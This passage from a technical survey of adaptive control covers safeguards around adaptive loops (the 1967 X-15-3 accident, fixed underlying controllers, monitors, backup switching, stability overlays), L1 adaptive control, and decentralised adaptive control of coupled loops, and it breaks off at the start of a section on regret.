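A controller can instead follow Åström's advice and stop adapting when the data are uninformative. This requires no added excitation, but the controller then keeps its old parameters, right or wrong, until something else excites the loop.

Lozano-Leal's regulator guarantees bounded signals without any probing. It identifies a sampled plant by least squares with a dead zone, then calculates inputs that would cancel the effect of the present state. This requires inverting an estimated matrix, so estimates close to an uncontrollable plant are dangerous, as in extreme bursting. The least-squares covariance matrix shows which parameter combinations the data have left uncertain. Lozano-Leal moves the estimate along these uncertain directions until the estimated matrix is safely invertible, which barely affects how well the model fits past data.

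The parameters converge, though not necessarily to the true values, and all signals stay bounded if the unmodeled dynamics are weak enough. The designer must know the plant's order and bounds on the disturbances and unmodeled dynamics. The regulator is also slow to react because, for a plant of order n, it works in cycles of 2n samples, applying n inputs calculated at the start and then n zeros. A disturbance that arrives early in a cycle gets no response until the next cycle. Lozano-Leal still sees a use for probing, at a tolerable level, to improve performance rather than to guarantee stability.

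A controller can also store the data from an informative manoeuvre so that it need not repeat it. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (Naveed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contrasts persistent excitation with finite excitation, which requires only that the stored records together contain information about every parameter. Its method keeps every parameter value consistent with all the records. Suppose a measurement equals θ times a known signal, with an error of at most 0.1. A signal of 1 and a measurement of 2.0 place θ between 1.9 and 2.1. A signal of 4 and a measurement of 8.1 narrow this to between 2.0 and 2.05, and later records cannot widen the range.

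Naveed and colleagues' planner, Dual-gatekeeper, treats exploration as a separate decision. Whenever it replans, it generates informative manoeuvres, each with a backup plan for continuing the mission without exploring. It discards candidates that fail a safety check or would exceed a budget for the extra cost, then picks the one that should reduce the uncertainty most. If none passes, it continues with its previous safe plan. They demonstrated it on a quadrotor with uncertain drag and a racing car with uncertain tyre friction. The quadrotor's safety check covers every parameter value still in the range and every disturbance up to a known bound, while the car's is probabilistic and relies on samples drawn uniformly from the remaining range.

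This handles safety better than shrinking noise does, because the planner checks each manoeuvre before it begins. But it assumes that the parameters stay constant throughout the mission. If θ in the example changed to 2.2, a later record with a signal of 0.5 and a measurement of 1.1 would still be consistent with the old range of 2.0 to 2.05, so the planner would keep checking manoeuvres against a range that no longer contained the true value.

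## What safeguards do engineers put around an adaptive loop?

The repairs described so far change the adaptive law or its signals. Engineers also protect the loop from outside, for example with a fixed controller underneath the adaptive part, a monitor that stops adaptation, or a backup that takes over. A fatal accident in 1967, long before the stability proofs, shows why this protection matters and how it can fail when it depends on a busy pilot.

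### The loss of the X-15-3

The X-15 was a rocket plane that flew to the edge of space. Only one of the three aircraft, the X-15-3, had an adaptive autopilot, Honeywell's MH-96. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised its gain until the loop began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation below a set size. It needed no measurements of airspeed or air density. The MH-96 flew 65 times, and NASA judged it better than the fixed-gain systems of the other two aircraft for flights out of the atmosphere.

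The method works only if the loop oscillates when the gain is too high, and often it didn't. In thin air the controls had almost no effect, so the gain rose to its maximum. During descent the controls regained their effect, but slack in the linkages could prevent any oscillation, leaving the gain too high until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack.

The control surfaces also could not move faster than 26 degrees per second. A surface at its speed limit lags behind its command, and the extra lag can destabilise the loop. Large, slow commands made this worse by saturating the electronics. The gain changer then could not detect the oscillation, so it raised the gain further. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, saturation in pitch could remove all control in roll. NASA reports that this happened briefly on two flights.

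On 15 November 1967, about a minute after launch, arcing in an experiment's motor disturbed the electrical system of the X-15-3. The aircraft slowly drifted off its heading and entered a spin at 230,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, came out of the spin at 118,000 feet in an inverted dive. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the MH-96 adaptive controller went into a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation, seven seconds later. It drove the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum speed, and after another 17 seconds the aircraft began to break up.

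According to NASA's *Michael J. Adams*, the accident board concluded that Adams had let the heading drift because he was distracted, misread a display and possibly had vertigo. It also found that the electrical disturbance had degraded the controls, and that the MH-96 autopilot then caused the break-up. Its two main recommendations, a heading display for ground controllers and medical screening for vertigo, did not concern the adaptive law.

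Later investigators attributed less of the accident to the pilot. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the only aerospace accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with adaptive flight control. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss of control to electrical, flight-control and instrument failures that also affected the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had impaired Adams during the boost phase or the experiments. They think he forgot to disengage the MH-96 when he switched to manual control of the thrusters, and that disengaging it would probably have prevented the limit cycle.

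Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2010), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited*, asked how the autopilot might have contributed to the crash and what a modern adaptive controller would have done. Their earlier conference paper, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (2008), describes a simulation of the flight. They had no recorded flight data, so they reconstructed the events from the radio transcript. They modelled the electrical disturbance as a sudden 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near peak altitude and spun, and its adaptive gain went into a limit cycle.

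The simulation only partly matches the real flight. The simulated aircraft never recovered from its spin, but the real one did, and its limit cycle began afterwards. The 80 per cent loss is also an assumption, and according to NASA's account the disturbance degraded control only slightly. The simulation shows only that a severe actuator fault could have produced much of what happened.

With the same fault, the modern controller completed the manoeuvre. One simulated fault cannot support the 2008 paper's broader conclusion that all 200 or so X-15 flights would have been safe with such a controller. The paper's actuator model limits how far the control surfaces can move, but the paper mentions no limit on how fast they can move, although the real surfaces were at their speed limit during the fatal oscillation. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019)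 notes that several earlier adaptive designs for limited actuators had left out rate limits.

### A fixed controller underneath

The modern design is still a good example of the first safeguard. It starts with a conventional controller, with gains computed in advance for ten points along the flight path. The reference model describes how this controller behaves on a healthy aircraft, so the adaptive part has nothing to correct until something goes wrong. Leakage keeps the adaptive parameters bounded, and switches on only when they exceed a preset size. The design also calculates how much of the tracking error comes from actuators at their limits and removes that part before adapting, since no parameter change can correct it.

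Jang, Annaswamy and Lavretsky prove in *Adaptive control of time-varying systems with gain-scheduling* that all signals in this kind of loop stay bounded if the commands vary slowly enough.

In the two-variable plant from the earlier sections, with a = 4 and μ = 0.05, any constant gain between 4 and 16 is stable. If a fixed controller supplies a gain of 8 and the adaptive part can add or subtract at most 3, the total stays between 5 and 11, which is within the stable range even if the adaptive law is wrong. The adaptation must also be slow, because a linear loop that is stable at every constant gain in a range can still become unstable if the gain changes quickly within that range.

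This safeguard requires the designer to already know a gain that works. As with projection, a slower actuator could make the allowed range unsafe.

### Monitors and backups

A monitor can stop adaptation when the signals carry too little information. It averages the matrix φφᵀ over a recent window and freezes the parameters if the smallest eigenvalue of that average is too low. This eigenvalue measures excitation in the weakest direction. Freezing follows Åström's advice not to adapt on bad data, but data corrupted by a disturbance can still pass the eigenvalue test.

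In the Rohrs run with a constant command of 2 and a disturbance of 0.5 sin 8t, the command alone would give an eigenvalue of zero, but the disturbance in the measured output raises it to about 0.07. That is three times the excitation from the sine-wave command at 1 radian per second in the previous section, so a threshold low enough to accept that useful command would also let this loop drift to instability. The monitor therefore has to count only variation that comes from the controller or the command, at frequencies where the model is reliable.

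A backup controller is a stronger safeguard because it can remove the adaptive law from the loop. Rohrs and colleagues accepted adaptive control on the condition that it had such a backup. But the switch must happen while the backup can still recover the plant. Suppose the plant is x' = 4x + u and the actuator cannot deliver more than 8 units. Once x exceeds 2, even full reverse input cannot stop it growing. With no control input, x goes from 1 to 2 in 0.17 seconds. A monitor that switches only when the error is obviously large would act too late, however good the backup is.

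On the X-15-3, the pilot was responsible for switching off the adaptive system. The autopilot had duplicate electronics and monitors for failed components, but duplicates don't protect against a flawed gain rule that both copies carry out correctly.

### Why a good model can mislead about the next controller

A supervisor could avoid late switching by predicting whether a new controller will work. It would need a model, but a model that fits data collected under one controller may be badly wrong about how the system behaves under another. Anderson's 2005 retrospective illustrates this with two transfer functions that look alike in open loop but behave very differently under a feedback gain of 100.

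The following pair has the same property:

P₁ = 1/(s + 1)

P₂ = 1/((s + 1)(0.025s + 1)²)

Without feedback, the responses of P₁ and P₂ to a unit step never differ by more than about 0.045, a difference that moderate noise could hide. With a feedback gain of 100, P₁ settles with a time constant of a hundredth of a second, but P₂ is unstable, as it is for any gain above 84.

Two plants can also behave very differently in open loop but almost identically in closed loop. For example, 1/(s + 1) is stable and 1/(s − 1) is unstable, but under a gain of 100 their closed-loop poles are at −101 and −99. Which data matter therefore depends on the controller the engineer intends to use, and an adaptive loop keeps changing its controller. A self-tuning regulator could obtain an excellent fit of P₁ to data from P₂, calculate a gain of 100 from it and destabilise the plant.

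Safe switching deals with this by rejecting any new controller that would destabilise a plant still consistent with the data. In the example, a supervisor that cannot yet distinguish P₁ from P₂ would reject the gain of 100 but could accept smaller increases. At a gain of 10, P₂ overshoots a step input by about 5 per cent and P₁ doesn't overshoot. At 30, P₂ overshoots by about 40 per cent. Each increase keeps both plants stable and makes the hidden lag easier to see, so the supervisor detects it well before the gain reaches 84.

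Multiple-model control uses a bank of models prepared in advance, each with its own controller. A supervisor runs all the models on live data and selects the controller whose model has recently predicted best, usually with a minimum waiting time to prevent rapid switching. After a sudden fault, the supervisor can switch directly to a suitable controller instead of gradually adjusting a parameter through values that make the loop unstable. Engineers can also test every controller beforehand. But the model that predicts best under the present controller may predict poorly once the controller changes, so the bank also needs a safety check.

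A supervisor can also judge controllers by their results, without any model. Rosa, Shamma and colleagues do this in *Stability Overlay for Adaptive Control Laws Applied to Linear Time-Invariant Systems*. An ordinary adaptive law proposes a controller from a finite set, and the overlay decides whether to allow it. After each trial the overlay compares the largest recent signal, with older values discounted, against a limit:

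new peak ≤ γ × old peak + l

where γ is below one and l allows for disturbances. With γ = 0.5 and l = 1, for example, a peak of 4 must fall to 3 or less. A controller that fails is disqualified. If every controller fails, the overlay readmits them all, with longer trials and a larger l.

The proof needs only one stabilising controller in the set. Once the trials are long enough and l is large enough, that controller always passes. The limits therefore stop growing, failures eventually end and all signals stay bounded. The designer does not have to know the size of the disturbance.

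Rosa and colleagues tried the overlay on the Rohrs run discussed above, varying each of the two gains from −50 to 50 in steps of 2, which gives about 2,500 controllers. The overlay reached a stabilising controller after two disqualifications, and the loop stayed stable to the end of the 2,000-second run.

The theorem does not bound how large the signals become before the last failure. Rosa and colleagues acknowledge that the transients may be unacceptable if a bad controller acts quickly and the trials are long. The X-15-3 broke up 17 seconds after its limit cycle began, so an overlay would have needed to identify the problem and find a working controller in less time than that.

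### Delay margins and certification

Certifying an aircraft requires evidence before flight that its controller will tolerate errors in the model. For a fixed linear controller, engineers express this tolerance as margins. A common requirement for flight control is that the loop remain stable if its gain doubles or halves, or if its phase lag increases by 45 degrees. The two-variable plant is stable for gains from 4 to 16, so only K = 8 meets the gain requirement, with a factor of two in both directions. An adaptive law may move K away from 8 without making the loop unstable, but this shrinks the margin.

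The delay margin is the longest extra delay a loop can tolerate. For the simple plant x' = 4x + u with a fixed gain K, it is

arccos(4/K)/√(K² − 16)

which is 0.17 seconds at K = 7 and 0.085 seconds at K = 16. An adaptive loop has no single value of K to put into this formula. Even the smallest margin over all the allowed gains would not settle the matter, because the delay also changes the signals that drive adaptation.

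In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues describe a gap between what flight certification needs and what adaptive theory provides. To address it, they use projection to make the loop behave like a linear one whose gains vary within known limits, and they derive a condition under which all signals stay bounded from any starting state of the plant. To apply this condition to a delay, they replace the delay with a ratio of polynomials that matches it over the frequencies of interest. The delay margin is the longest delay for which the match is good enough.

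The condition is very restrictive, and Matsutani and colleagues say it essentially requires a stable plant. For example, with a first-order plant, a reference model that decays at rate 3 and the simplest of their approximations, the condition allows adaptive feedback to change the plant's decay rate by less than 0.75. The plant must therefore already decay at a rate of at least 2.25 without control.

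The proof estimates the solution of a matrix equation with a formula that is valid only for a special class of matrices, which does not include the delay approximation. Solving the equation directly tightens the limit from 0.75 to about 0.1. The work shows that an adaptive loop can have a guaranteed delay margin in principle, but the guarantee excludes the unstable plants for which feedback is essential.

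### L1 adaptive control

L1 adaptive control tries to make adaptation fast without losing margin. In its simplest form, the controller treats everything it doesn't know about the plant as one unknown input σ. A predictor runs alongside the plant:

x̂' = −mx̂ + u + σ̂, with σ̂' = −Γ(x̂ − x)

Here m is the decay rate that the designer wants, σ̂ is the estimate of σ, and Γ is the adaptation gain. A low-pass filter with bandwidth ω removes the fast part of σ̂, and the controller cancels what remains. The estimate can therefore change very quickly while the filter limits how fast the plant's input changes. Hovakimyan, a leading developer of the method, presents this as a separation between adaptation and robustness, and lists flight tests on piloted aircraft among the method's applications.

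Ioannou, Annaswamy and co-authors criticized the method in print in 2014, and its proponents replied. A short calculation shows why the disagreement matters.

1. As Γ grows, the predictor follows the plant ever more closely, and σ̂ approaches x' + mx − u.

2. For a command of zero, the control is the filtered value of −σ̂. The filter obeys u' = −ω(u + σ̂).

3. Substituting the first result into the second, u cancels on the right and leaves u' = −ω(x' + mx).

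4. Integrating gives u = −ωx − ωm × (the integral of x), apart from a constant.

This is a proportional-integral controller, the standard fixed controller in industry. In the limit of fast adaptation, it no longer adapts, and the filter's bandwidth ω becomes its feedback gain. Versions that estimate parameters instead of σ approach the same limit as long as their estimates stay within bounds.

The lag in the plant therefore limits ω much as it limited K. On the two-variable plant with m = 1, the limiting controller is stable for ω between about 4.6 and 14.5. With m = 3, no value of ω makes it stable, although a plain proportional gain between 4 and 16 stabilizes the plant.

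Fast estimation can amplify disturbances. With m = 1 and Γ = 10,000, the estimator has a barely damped resonance at 100 radians per second, where it magnifies a disturbance about a hundredfold. After a filter with ω = 8, the disturbance reaching the input is still about eight times its original size. The filter alone therefore does not make raising Γ harmless, though designers can also add damping to the predictor.

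The sceptics are therefore right that a linear design could match what fast adaptation alone achieves. The defenders still have a good practical argument, because engineers can analyse the limiting loop with the same margins they use for any other flight controller. That makes L1 control easier to certify than a law whose gain can drift, but its robustness comes from a filter that the designer must fix in advance, using knowledge of the plant's lag.

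## What happens when coupled loops adapt at the same time?

Every loop discussed so far has operated alone. In a power network or a chain of heated pipes, several controllers act on different parts of one plant, and each part affects the others. A single central controller could account for these effects, but it would need all the measurements in one place. Engineers therefore often give each subsystem its own controller, which uses only local measurements. If each controller adapts, the arrangement is called decentralised adaptive control.

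Ioannou (1986), in *Decentralized adaptive control of interconnected systems*, showed that a decentralised adaptive scheme, in which each controller is designed as if its subsystem were alone, can become unstable no matter how weak the coupling between subsystems is. Fixed linear controllers designed this way remain stable if the coupling is weak enough, because each stable loop has some margin that such coupling cannot use up.

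### Why weakness is no protection

Parameter drift is enough to produce this result. Take the two-variable plant of Ioannou and Kokotovic, with a = 4, μ = 0.05 and the law K' = 5y², which is stable on its own for a fixed K between 4 and 16. Put two copies side by side. Loop 2 holds its output at 1, which requires a steady input of −4. A fraction b of that input leaks into loop 1, whose task is to hold its output at zero, and nothing leaks back. (The numbers in this example and in the two-loop example below are calculated from the equations and come from no published study.)

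To loop 1, the leak is a constant load that its controller can reduce but never remove. Its gain therefore drifts upwards, as it did with a sensor offset. If it starts from K = 7, it reaches the limit of 16 after

- 12 minutes when b = 0.1,
- 20 hours when b = 0.01,
- 82 days when b = 0.001.

Making the coupling ten times weaker delays loop 1's failure by a factor of a hundred, but any coupling, however weak, eventually causes it. Loop 2 meanwhile works perfectly. Without the actuator lag, loop 1 would not become unstable, but its gain would still grow without bound.

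### A neighbour whose behaviour changes

The coupling usually runs both ways. When controller 1 changes its input, some of the effect reaches subsystem 2, controller 2 reacts, and part of that reaction feeds back into subsystem 1. Controller 1's design model contains none of this, so the neighbouring loop acts as unmodeled dynamics. These dynamics change as controller 2 adapts, whereas those of an unmodeled actuator stay the same from one hour to the next.

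Suppose each of the two plants now receives its own input plus b times the other's. If both controllers have the same fixed gain K, the pair splits into two independent parts.

1. Add the two outputs. Their sum behaves like a single loop with gain (1 + b)K, because the two inputs reinforce each other.

2. Subtract them. Their difference behaves like a single loop with gain (1 − b)K, because the inputs partly cancel.

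3. A single loop needs a gain between a and 1/μ − a. Both parts must satisfy this, so K must lie between a/(1 − b) and (1/μ − a)/(1 + b).

The coupling therefore raises the lower limit of the stable range and reduces the upper limit. The last two columns of the table show how long the gains take to drift from K = 9 to the upper limit when each sensor has an offset of size 0.1.

| Coupling b | Stable range for equal gains | Drift time, offsets of the same sign | Drift time, offsets of opposite sign |
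|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 16 | 668 s | 668 s |
| 0.1 | 4.4 to 14.5 | 577 s | 316 s |
| 0.3 | 5.7 to 12.3 | 408 s | 51 s |
| 0.5 | 8 to 10.7 | 242 s | 2 to 3 s |
| 0.6 | none | – | – |

Offsets of opposite sign are much worse because the two controllers then work against each other. At b = 0.5 and K = 9, each controller's correction undoes half of the other's, and the measured errors head for 0.8. With offsets of the same sign they would be about 0.04. The adaptive law squares the error, so the gains race upwards. (The usual calculation assumes that K moves slowly, which is a poor assumption in this one case, so the 2 to 3 seconds come from a rough numerical integration.)

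The two gains need not be equal, and then each controller's stable range depends on where its neighbour's gain happens to be. For b = 0.5:

| Neighbour's gain | Stable range for the controller's own gain |
|---|---|
| 6 | none |
| 7 | 9.6 to 13.4 |
| 9 | 7.3 to 12.1 |
| 12 | 6.4 to 9.1 |
| 14 | none |

Suppose controller 1 has settled at a gain of 10 while its neighbour's gain is 9, and the pair is stable. If the neighbour's gain then drifts past 11.3, the pair becomes unstable, although controller 1's gain has not changed and is still well inside the range that would be safe for it alone. An engineer who examined only subsystem 1 would find no fault in it.

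Projection has the same problem. A cap of 12 keeps either loop stable on its own, so it meets Hussain and colleagues' condition that the loop be stable with the gain frozen at the cap. But with both gains at 12 and b = 0.5, the sum of the outputs behaves like a loop with a gain of 18, which is unstable, even though each controller would have passed every test separately. A cap of 10 on both would work, as would a cap of 12 if b were below a third, so the designer has to know something about the coupling as well as about each plant.

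Leakage can also fail by pulling the gains below the lower end of the range. With σ = 0.06 and an offset of 0.1, a single loop settled at K = 5.55. For the coupled pair with offsets of the same sign, the corresponding balance is at K = 3.9, below the lower limit of 8. The difference between the outputs then grows until the error is large enough to raise the gains again.

A starting point that was safe for a single loop can destabilize two coupled loops. From y = 1 and K = 3, the single loop brought its output to zero, and its final gain was 6.4 in the simple model without lag. If the pair starts with outputs of 1 and −1, the same kind of calculation gives a final gain of 13.9, well above the limit of 10.7. The difference between the outputs doesn't begin to shrink until the gains pass 8, and by then the outputs are large.

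### Couplings that high gain can overcome

Theorists have nevertheless proved that many coupled adaptive loops are stable. Some of the theorems allow strong coupling but restrict where it enters each subsystem. In the simplest case, it enters at the same point as the control input, so the controller could in principle cancel it.

Take two simple plants without lag, each affected by the other's output:

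x₁' = ax₁ + cx₂ + u₁

x₂' = ax₂ + cx₁ + u₂

Each controller uses the familiar u = −Kx and K' = γx², with its own gain. Now add up the energy functions of the two loops, exactly as in the six-step proof. The unknown gains cancel as before, and what remains is

V' = −(M − a)(x₁² + x₂²) + 2cx₁x₂

Since 2x₁x₂ is never larger than x₁² + x₂², V' is negative or zero whenever M exceeds a + |c|. The designer doesn't need to know M, so both outputs go to zero however strong the coupling is, even if its strength is unknown.

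*High gain adaptive control of decentralized systems* (Gavel and Siljak, 1985) extends this idea to a much wider class of subsystems. Tracking errors and gains end up in a bounded set. If each controller measures its whole local state, the designer can make the remaining errors as small as desired, but this requires high feedback gains. According to the revised version, *High gain adaptive control of decentralized systems. Revision 1*, the gains rise automatically to the level the coupling requires.

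The need for high gain is a problem because actuator lag limits how high the gain can go. If the two plants above have the actuator lag of the running example, equal gains must lie between 4 + c and 16 − c. At c = 5 the range is 9 to 11, and at c = 6 no such gains exist, but the adaptive law would still raise the gains. When the coupling enters in the right place, the proof works for any coupling strength only if nothing limits the gain.

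In the earlier two-loop example, each plant received the other plant's input instead of the other plant's output, so raising the gains strengthens the coupling as well as the control. Without lag, a similar energy function still proves the pair stable if b is below 1. With the lag, the limit on b was 0.6.

### Thirty thermosyphon loops

A favourable structure can let the basic law work on difficult systems, as in a recent application to thermosyphons. A thermosyphon is a closed pipe, heated at the bottom and cooled at the top, in which warm fluid rises and circulates without a pump. Engineers use groups of them to cool servers and to remove heat from shut-down nuclear reactors. With strong heating, the flow becomes chaotic and may reverse direction at irregular intervals. Loops exchange heat and momentum where they touch, so a chaotic loop disturbs its neighbours.

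Dey and Wu (2026), in *Stability Analysis of Decentralized Adaptive Control of Laterally Coupled Multi-Loop Thermosyphon System*, model a row of N such loops, with three state variables for each. One of them, y, describes the temperature difference across the loop. Each controller measures only its own y and applies u = −ky with

k' = βy²

This is the law of the six-step proof, with no leakage, cap or dead zone.

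For fixed gains, their stability condition is

g (R_max/R_min − 1) < 1

where g, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the momentum coupling and R, the Rayleigh number, measures how strongly a loop is heated. If the condition holds, the whole row is stable once every gain is high enough. When all loops have the same heating, the condition always holds, and any gain above R is sufficient, however many loops there are.

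The coupling does so little harm because it is proportional to the difference between adjacent loops, as in ordinary friction or heat conduction, and so evens out their motion. Unequal heating upsets this balance in the energy function, so the condition includes the ratio of the largest to the smallest R. The condition does not depend on the strength of the heat exchange.

When R and the couplings are unknown, the adaptive law sets the gains. The argument in the six-step proof also shows here that all the flows come to rest and each gain settles at a constant. Dey and Wu call that constant the stabilising threshold, but their proof doesn't establish this, for the same reason that K did not identify the plant in the scalar example.

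The simulation had 30 loops, with Rayleigh numbers from 25 to 55, a momentum coupling of 0.1 and gains starting at zero. With these values, the left side of the condition is only 0.12. The 90 state variables settled about 8 seconds after the controllers were switched on.

In another simulation, Dey and Wu had the middle loop in a row of three follow a sine wave while its neighbours remained chaotic. The loop followed the wave with a small error that did not disappear, because the neighbours kept disturbing it. Dey and Wu call this bounded tracking, and it may look that way over the length of a plot. But under this law an error that never disappears makes the gain drift upwards forever, as in loop 1 of the first example. Their model has no lag in the heater or the sensor, so a high gain would do no harm in the simulation, but it would on real equipment.

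### Theorems that need weak coupling

Repairs that work for single loops do not automatically work for coupled ones. A dead zone, for instance, requires a bound on the disturbance. When the disturbance comes from a neighbouring loop, it is bounded only if that loop is stable, which may in turn depend on the first loop being stable. Any stability proof has to avoid this circular reasoning.

Ioannou's 1986 paper gives new adaptive controllers for coupled subsystems of relative degree one or two, and sufficient conditions under which the states and the parameter errors converge exponentially to a bounded set. Without coupling or disturbances, the tracking errors go to zero.

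*Decentralized indirect adaptive control* (Praly and Trulsson, 1986) treats digital controllers and removes the restriction on relative degree. Each controller estimates a model of its own subsystem as if the others did not exist, then calculates its feedback from the estimates. It also uses projection to keep the estimates inside a sphere, and normalisation based on local signals. The theorem assumes that everything the local model omits, including coupling and fast dynamics, produces an error no larger than a fixed fraction of the recent signals in all the subsystems, plus a bounded disturbance. If this fraction is below some threshold, all signals stay bounded. The theorem also assumes that the estimated models never come close to being uncontrollable, a problem that Praly and Trulsson set aside.

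Bounded signals can still burst. Praly and Trulsson prove that each local prediction error must return to a reasonable size within a limited number of steps, so large errors can recur but cannot last indefinitely. The longest possible wait grows with the square of the sphere's radius, so a designer who doubles the radius as a precaution allows bursts to last up to four times as long. Tsakalis later found a similar drawback to large allowed sets in single loops.

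Normalisation by local signals causes a particular difficulty here. Subsystem 1 may be almost at rest while subsystem 2 is oscillating with large amplitude. The error that reaches subsystem 1 is then very large compared with its own signals, and Wen pointed out in 1997 that local information may not be enough to bound it.

In *Decentralized Model Reference Adaptive Control Without Restriction on Subsystem Relative Degrees*, Wen and Soh (1999) avoid this problem without any exchange of information. Their controllers use conventional MRAC with projection and a simple local normalisation. The proof follows whichever subsystem currently has the largest signals.

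1. Every neighbour's signals are smaller than those of this subsystem, so the error they cause is at most a fixed multiple of its own signals. For this subsystem, local normalisation is sufficient.

2. If the coupling is weak enough, the usual single-loop argument then shows that its signals cannot grow beyond a certain bound.

3. If another subsystem overtakes it, the argument starts again for that one. The history it inherits already respects the bound, so the bound does not grow with each change of leader.

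The controllers need no knowledge of the coupling, but the theorem applies only when the coupling is weaker than a threshold. It allows bounded disturbances and guarantees that the tracking error is small on average, so occasional bursts are still possible.

How strong a coupling may be depends partly on whether it has memory. A static coupling depends only on the neighbour's present output, while a dynamic one also depends on its past output, for example because the effect has to travel through a pipe wall. In *Robust decentralized adaptive stabilization of interconnected systems with guaranteed transient performance*, Zhang, Wen and Soh (2000) allow static couplings of any strength if the feedback gains are high enough, but require dynamic couplings to be weak. This fits the two kinds of example above, because a controller can overpower an effect that arrives at once, but one that arrives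 late may come back in step with the error.

Most of these theorems assume that coupling comes from the neighbours' outputs. Wen, Zhou and Wang (2009), in *Decentralized adaptive backstepping stabilization of interconnected systems with dynamic input and output*, also include coupling from the neighbours' inputs, as in the two-loop example. They use backstepping, a standard recursive design method, without any of the usual repairs, and prove that all outputs go to zero if the coupling is below some threshold. They present this as an advantage over the conventional controllers that Rohrs and colleagues had shown to be fragile.

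The comparison is a little generous, because their plant model has no external disturbance, and persistent disturbances caused the drift in Rohrs's runs. The theorem also requires each input coupling to be stable and to act more slowly (have a higher relative degree) than the neighbour's own control. The two-loop example violates both requirements, since the neighbour's input passes through an unstable plant and arrives as quickly as the local one.

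None of these results contradicts Ioannou's warning, which is about adaptive laws without suitable modifications or structure. The theorems state which modifications or structure are enough. But proving that a threshold exists, without giving its value, is of limited use to an engineer who has to decide whether the coupling in a particular plant is below it.

### What the controllers can tell each other

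Controllers that share information can tolerate stronger coupling. They may share it in advance, while they run, or both.

Kumpati Narendra, who co-wrote two of the original stability proofs, worked on this problem with Nicholas Oleng and Snehasis Mukhopadhyay. In *Decentralized Control and Decentralized Adaptive Control* (Narendra, 2006), each controller has the reference models of all the others, which specify how its neighbours are supposed to behave. It has no access to their actual behaviour, so it uses the intended behaviour instead.

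For subsystem 1, the coupling adds a term lx₂, where l is unknown. The controller subtracts l̂m₂, where m₂ is the state of the neighbour's reference model and l̂ is an estimate of l. The remaining error is

lx₂ − l̂m₂ = (l − l̂)m₂ + l(x₂ − m₂)

The first part is an ordinary parameter error multiplied by a known signal, which a suitable adaptive law can cancel in the Lyapunov proof. The second is proportional to the neighbour's tracking error, and a fixed feedback term with a high enough gain can outweigh it. For two scalar subsystems whose reference models decay at rate 3, with a coupling of l = 4, the gain must exceed 1.33 by Narendra's formula. With six subsystems, this threshold is five times as high. When the gain is above the threshold, all tracking errors go to zero without any communication during operation.

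The proof applies only when the coupling enters at the control input and the designer knows its strength well enough to choose the fixed gain. Within those limits, the method achieves a result that controllers cannot achieve by treating their neighbours as disturbances. In Narendra's simulations, controllers that treated their neighbours this way never reached their targets, and some of the systems became unstable.

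However, the transients were very poor. Two coupled subsystems had to follow sine waves of amplitudes 5 and 2.5. Narendra and colleagues let each subsystem broadcast its true state whenever its tracking error exceeded a threshold, and counted the messages over 100,000 steps.

| Error that triggers a message | Messages sent by each subsystem | Overshoot of each subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (always send) | 100,000 and 100,000 | 8.4 and 4.5 |
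| 1 | 75 and 85 | 8.6 and 4.8 |
| 5 | 11 and 5 | 13.3 and 9.2 |
| 10 | 6 and 4 | 16.7 and 21.5 |
| never send | 0 and 0 | 68.6 and 57.0 |

With six subsystems, the overshoot was 33 under constant communication, 41 when the subsystem in question sent only 313 messages, and more than 1,000 with no messages. The theorem guarantees that the errors would still have gone to zero eventually, but few machines would survive an overshoot that large.

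A few messages help so much because nearly all of them are sent at the start, when the neighbours are far from their reference models and the assumption that they are on target is least accurate. Switching between real and assumed values doesn't endanger stability, because the same Lyapunov function works for both, so the designer can choose when to communicate based on performance alone. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and without noise.

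A neighbouring subsystem with a fault may stop following its reference model altogether. Patre and Joshi address this problem for NASA in *Decentralized Adaptive Control of Systems with Uncertain Interconnections, Plant-Model Mismatch and Actuator Failures*. Their controllers also have access to all the reference models, but each subsystem estimates how far it departs from its own model and adjusts that model accordingly.

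Communication between controllers can also fix normalisation. In *Decentralized indirect adaptive control of interconnected systems*, Datta and Ioannou (1991) give every controller the outputs of all subsystems, so that a controller whose own subsystem is at rest adapts more slowly when a neighbouring one is oscillating. In *Discrete-time decentralized adaptive control* (1988), the system remains globally stable under any finite communication delay, although a longer delay gives a larger bound on the remaining tracking error. Delay is tolerable there because the exchanged signals only set the speed of adaptation.

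Timing matters more if the controllers use the messages for control itself. In the two-loop example, the controllers could continuously exchange their inputs, and each could subtract the effect it expects from the other's input. If they correctly assume b = 0.5, the full range of workable common gains, 4 to 16, returns. If they assume 0.5 but the true value is 0.6, where no common gain worked before, gains from 5 to 15 still work. These figures assume instant messages. The actuator that limits the gain has a time constant of only 0.05 seconds, so a similar message delay would add a new lag to the loop.

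## Does low regret mean a stable loop?

The stability theorems described so far establish whether a loop's signals stay bounded. Learning theorists usually prove instead that a controller has low regret, meaning that its total cost is little more than that of the best policy in a comparison class. A loop without disturbances is stable if its regret stays below a fixed bound forever. But the usual guarantee lets regret grow as √T over T steps. This limits the average cost but still allows a large excursion at any one moment.

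In control, a policy's past decisions affect its present state, so a comparison with another policy must include those effects. Suppose a heating controller has let a room cool to 5 degrees. From there, even the best policy would heat at full power, so judging each decision only at the temperature reached would reveal no mistake. Policy regret instead compares the learner with a run in which the other policy controlled the heating from the start and the room never got cold.

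### Acting on past disturbances

*Introduction to Online Control* (Hazan and Singh, 2022) presents online nonstochastic control, which judges controllers by their regret under arbitrary disturbances. An adversary chooses both the costs and the disturbances, so nobody can define an optimal policy in advance. The learner has to do nearly as well as the policy that was best in hindsight for the disturbances that occurred.

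Agarwal, Bullins and colleagues (2019), in *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances*, gave an efficient algorithm for the plant

x(next) = Ax + Bu + w

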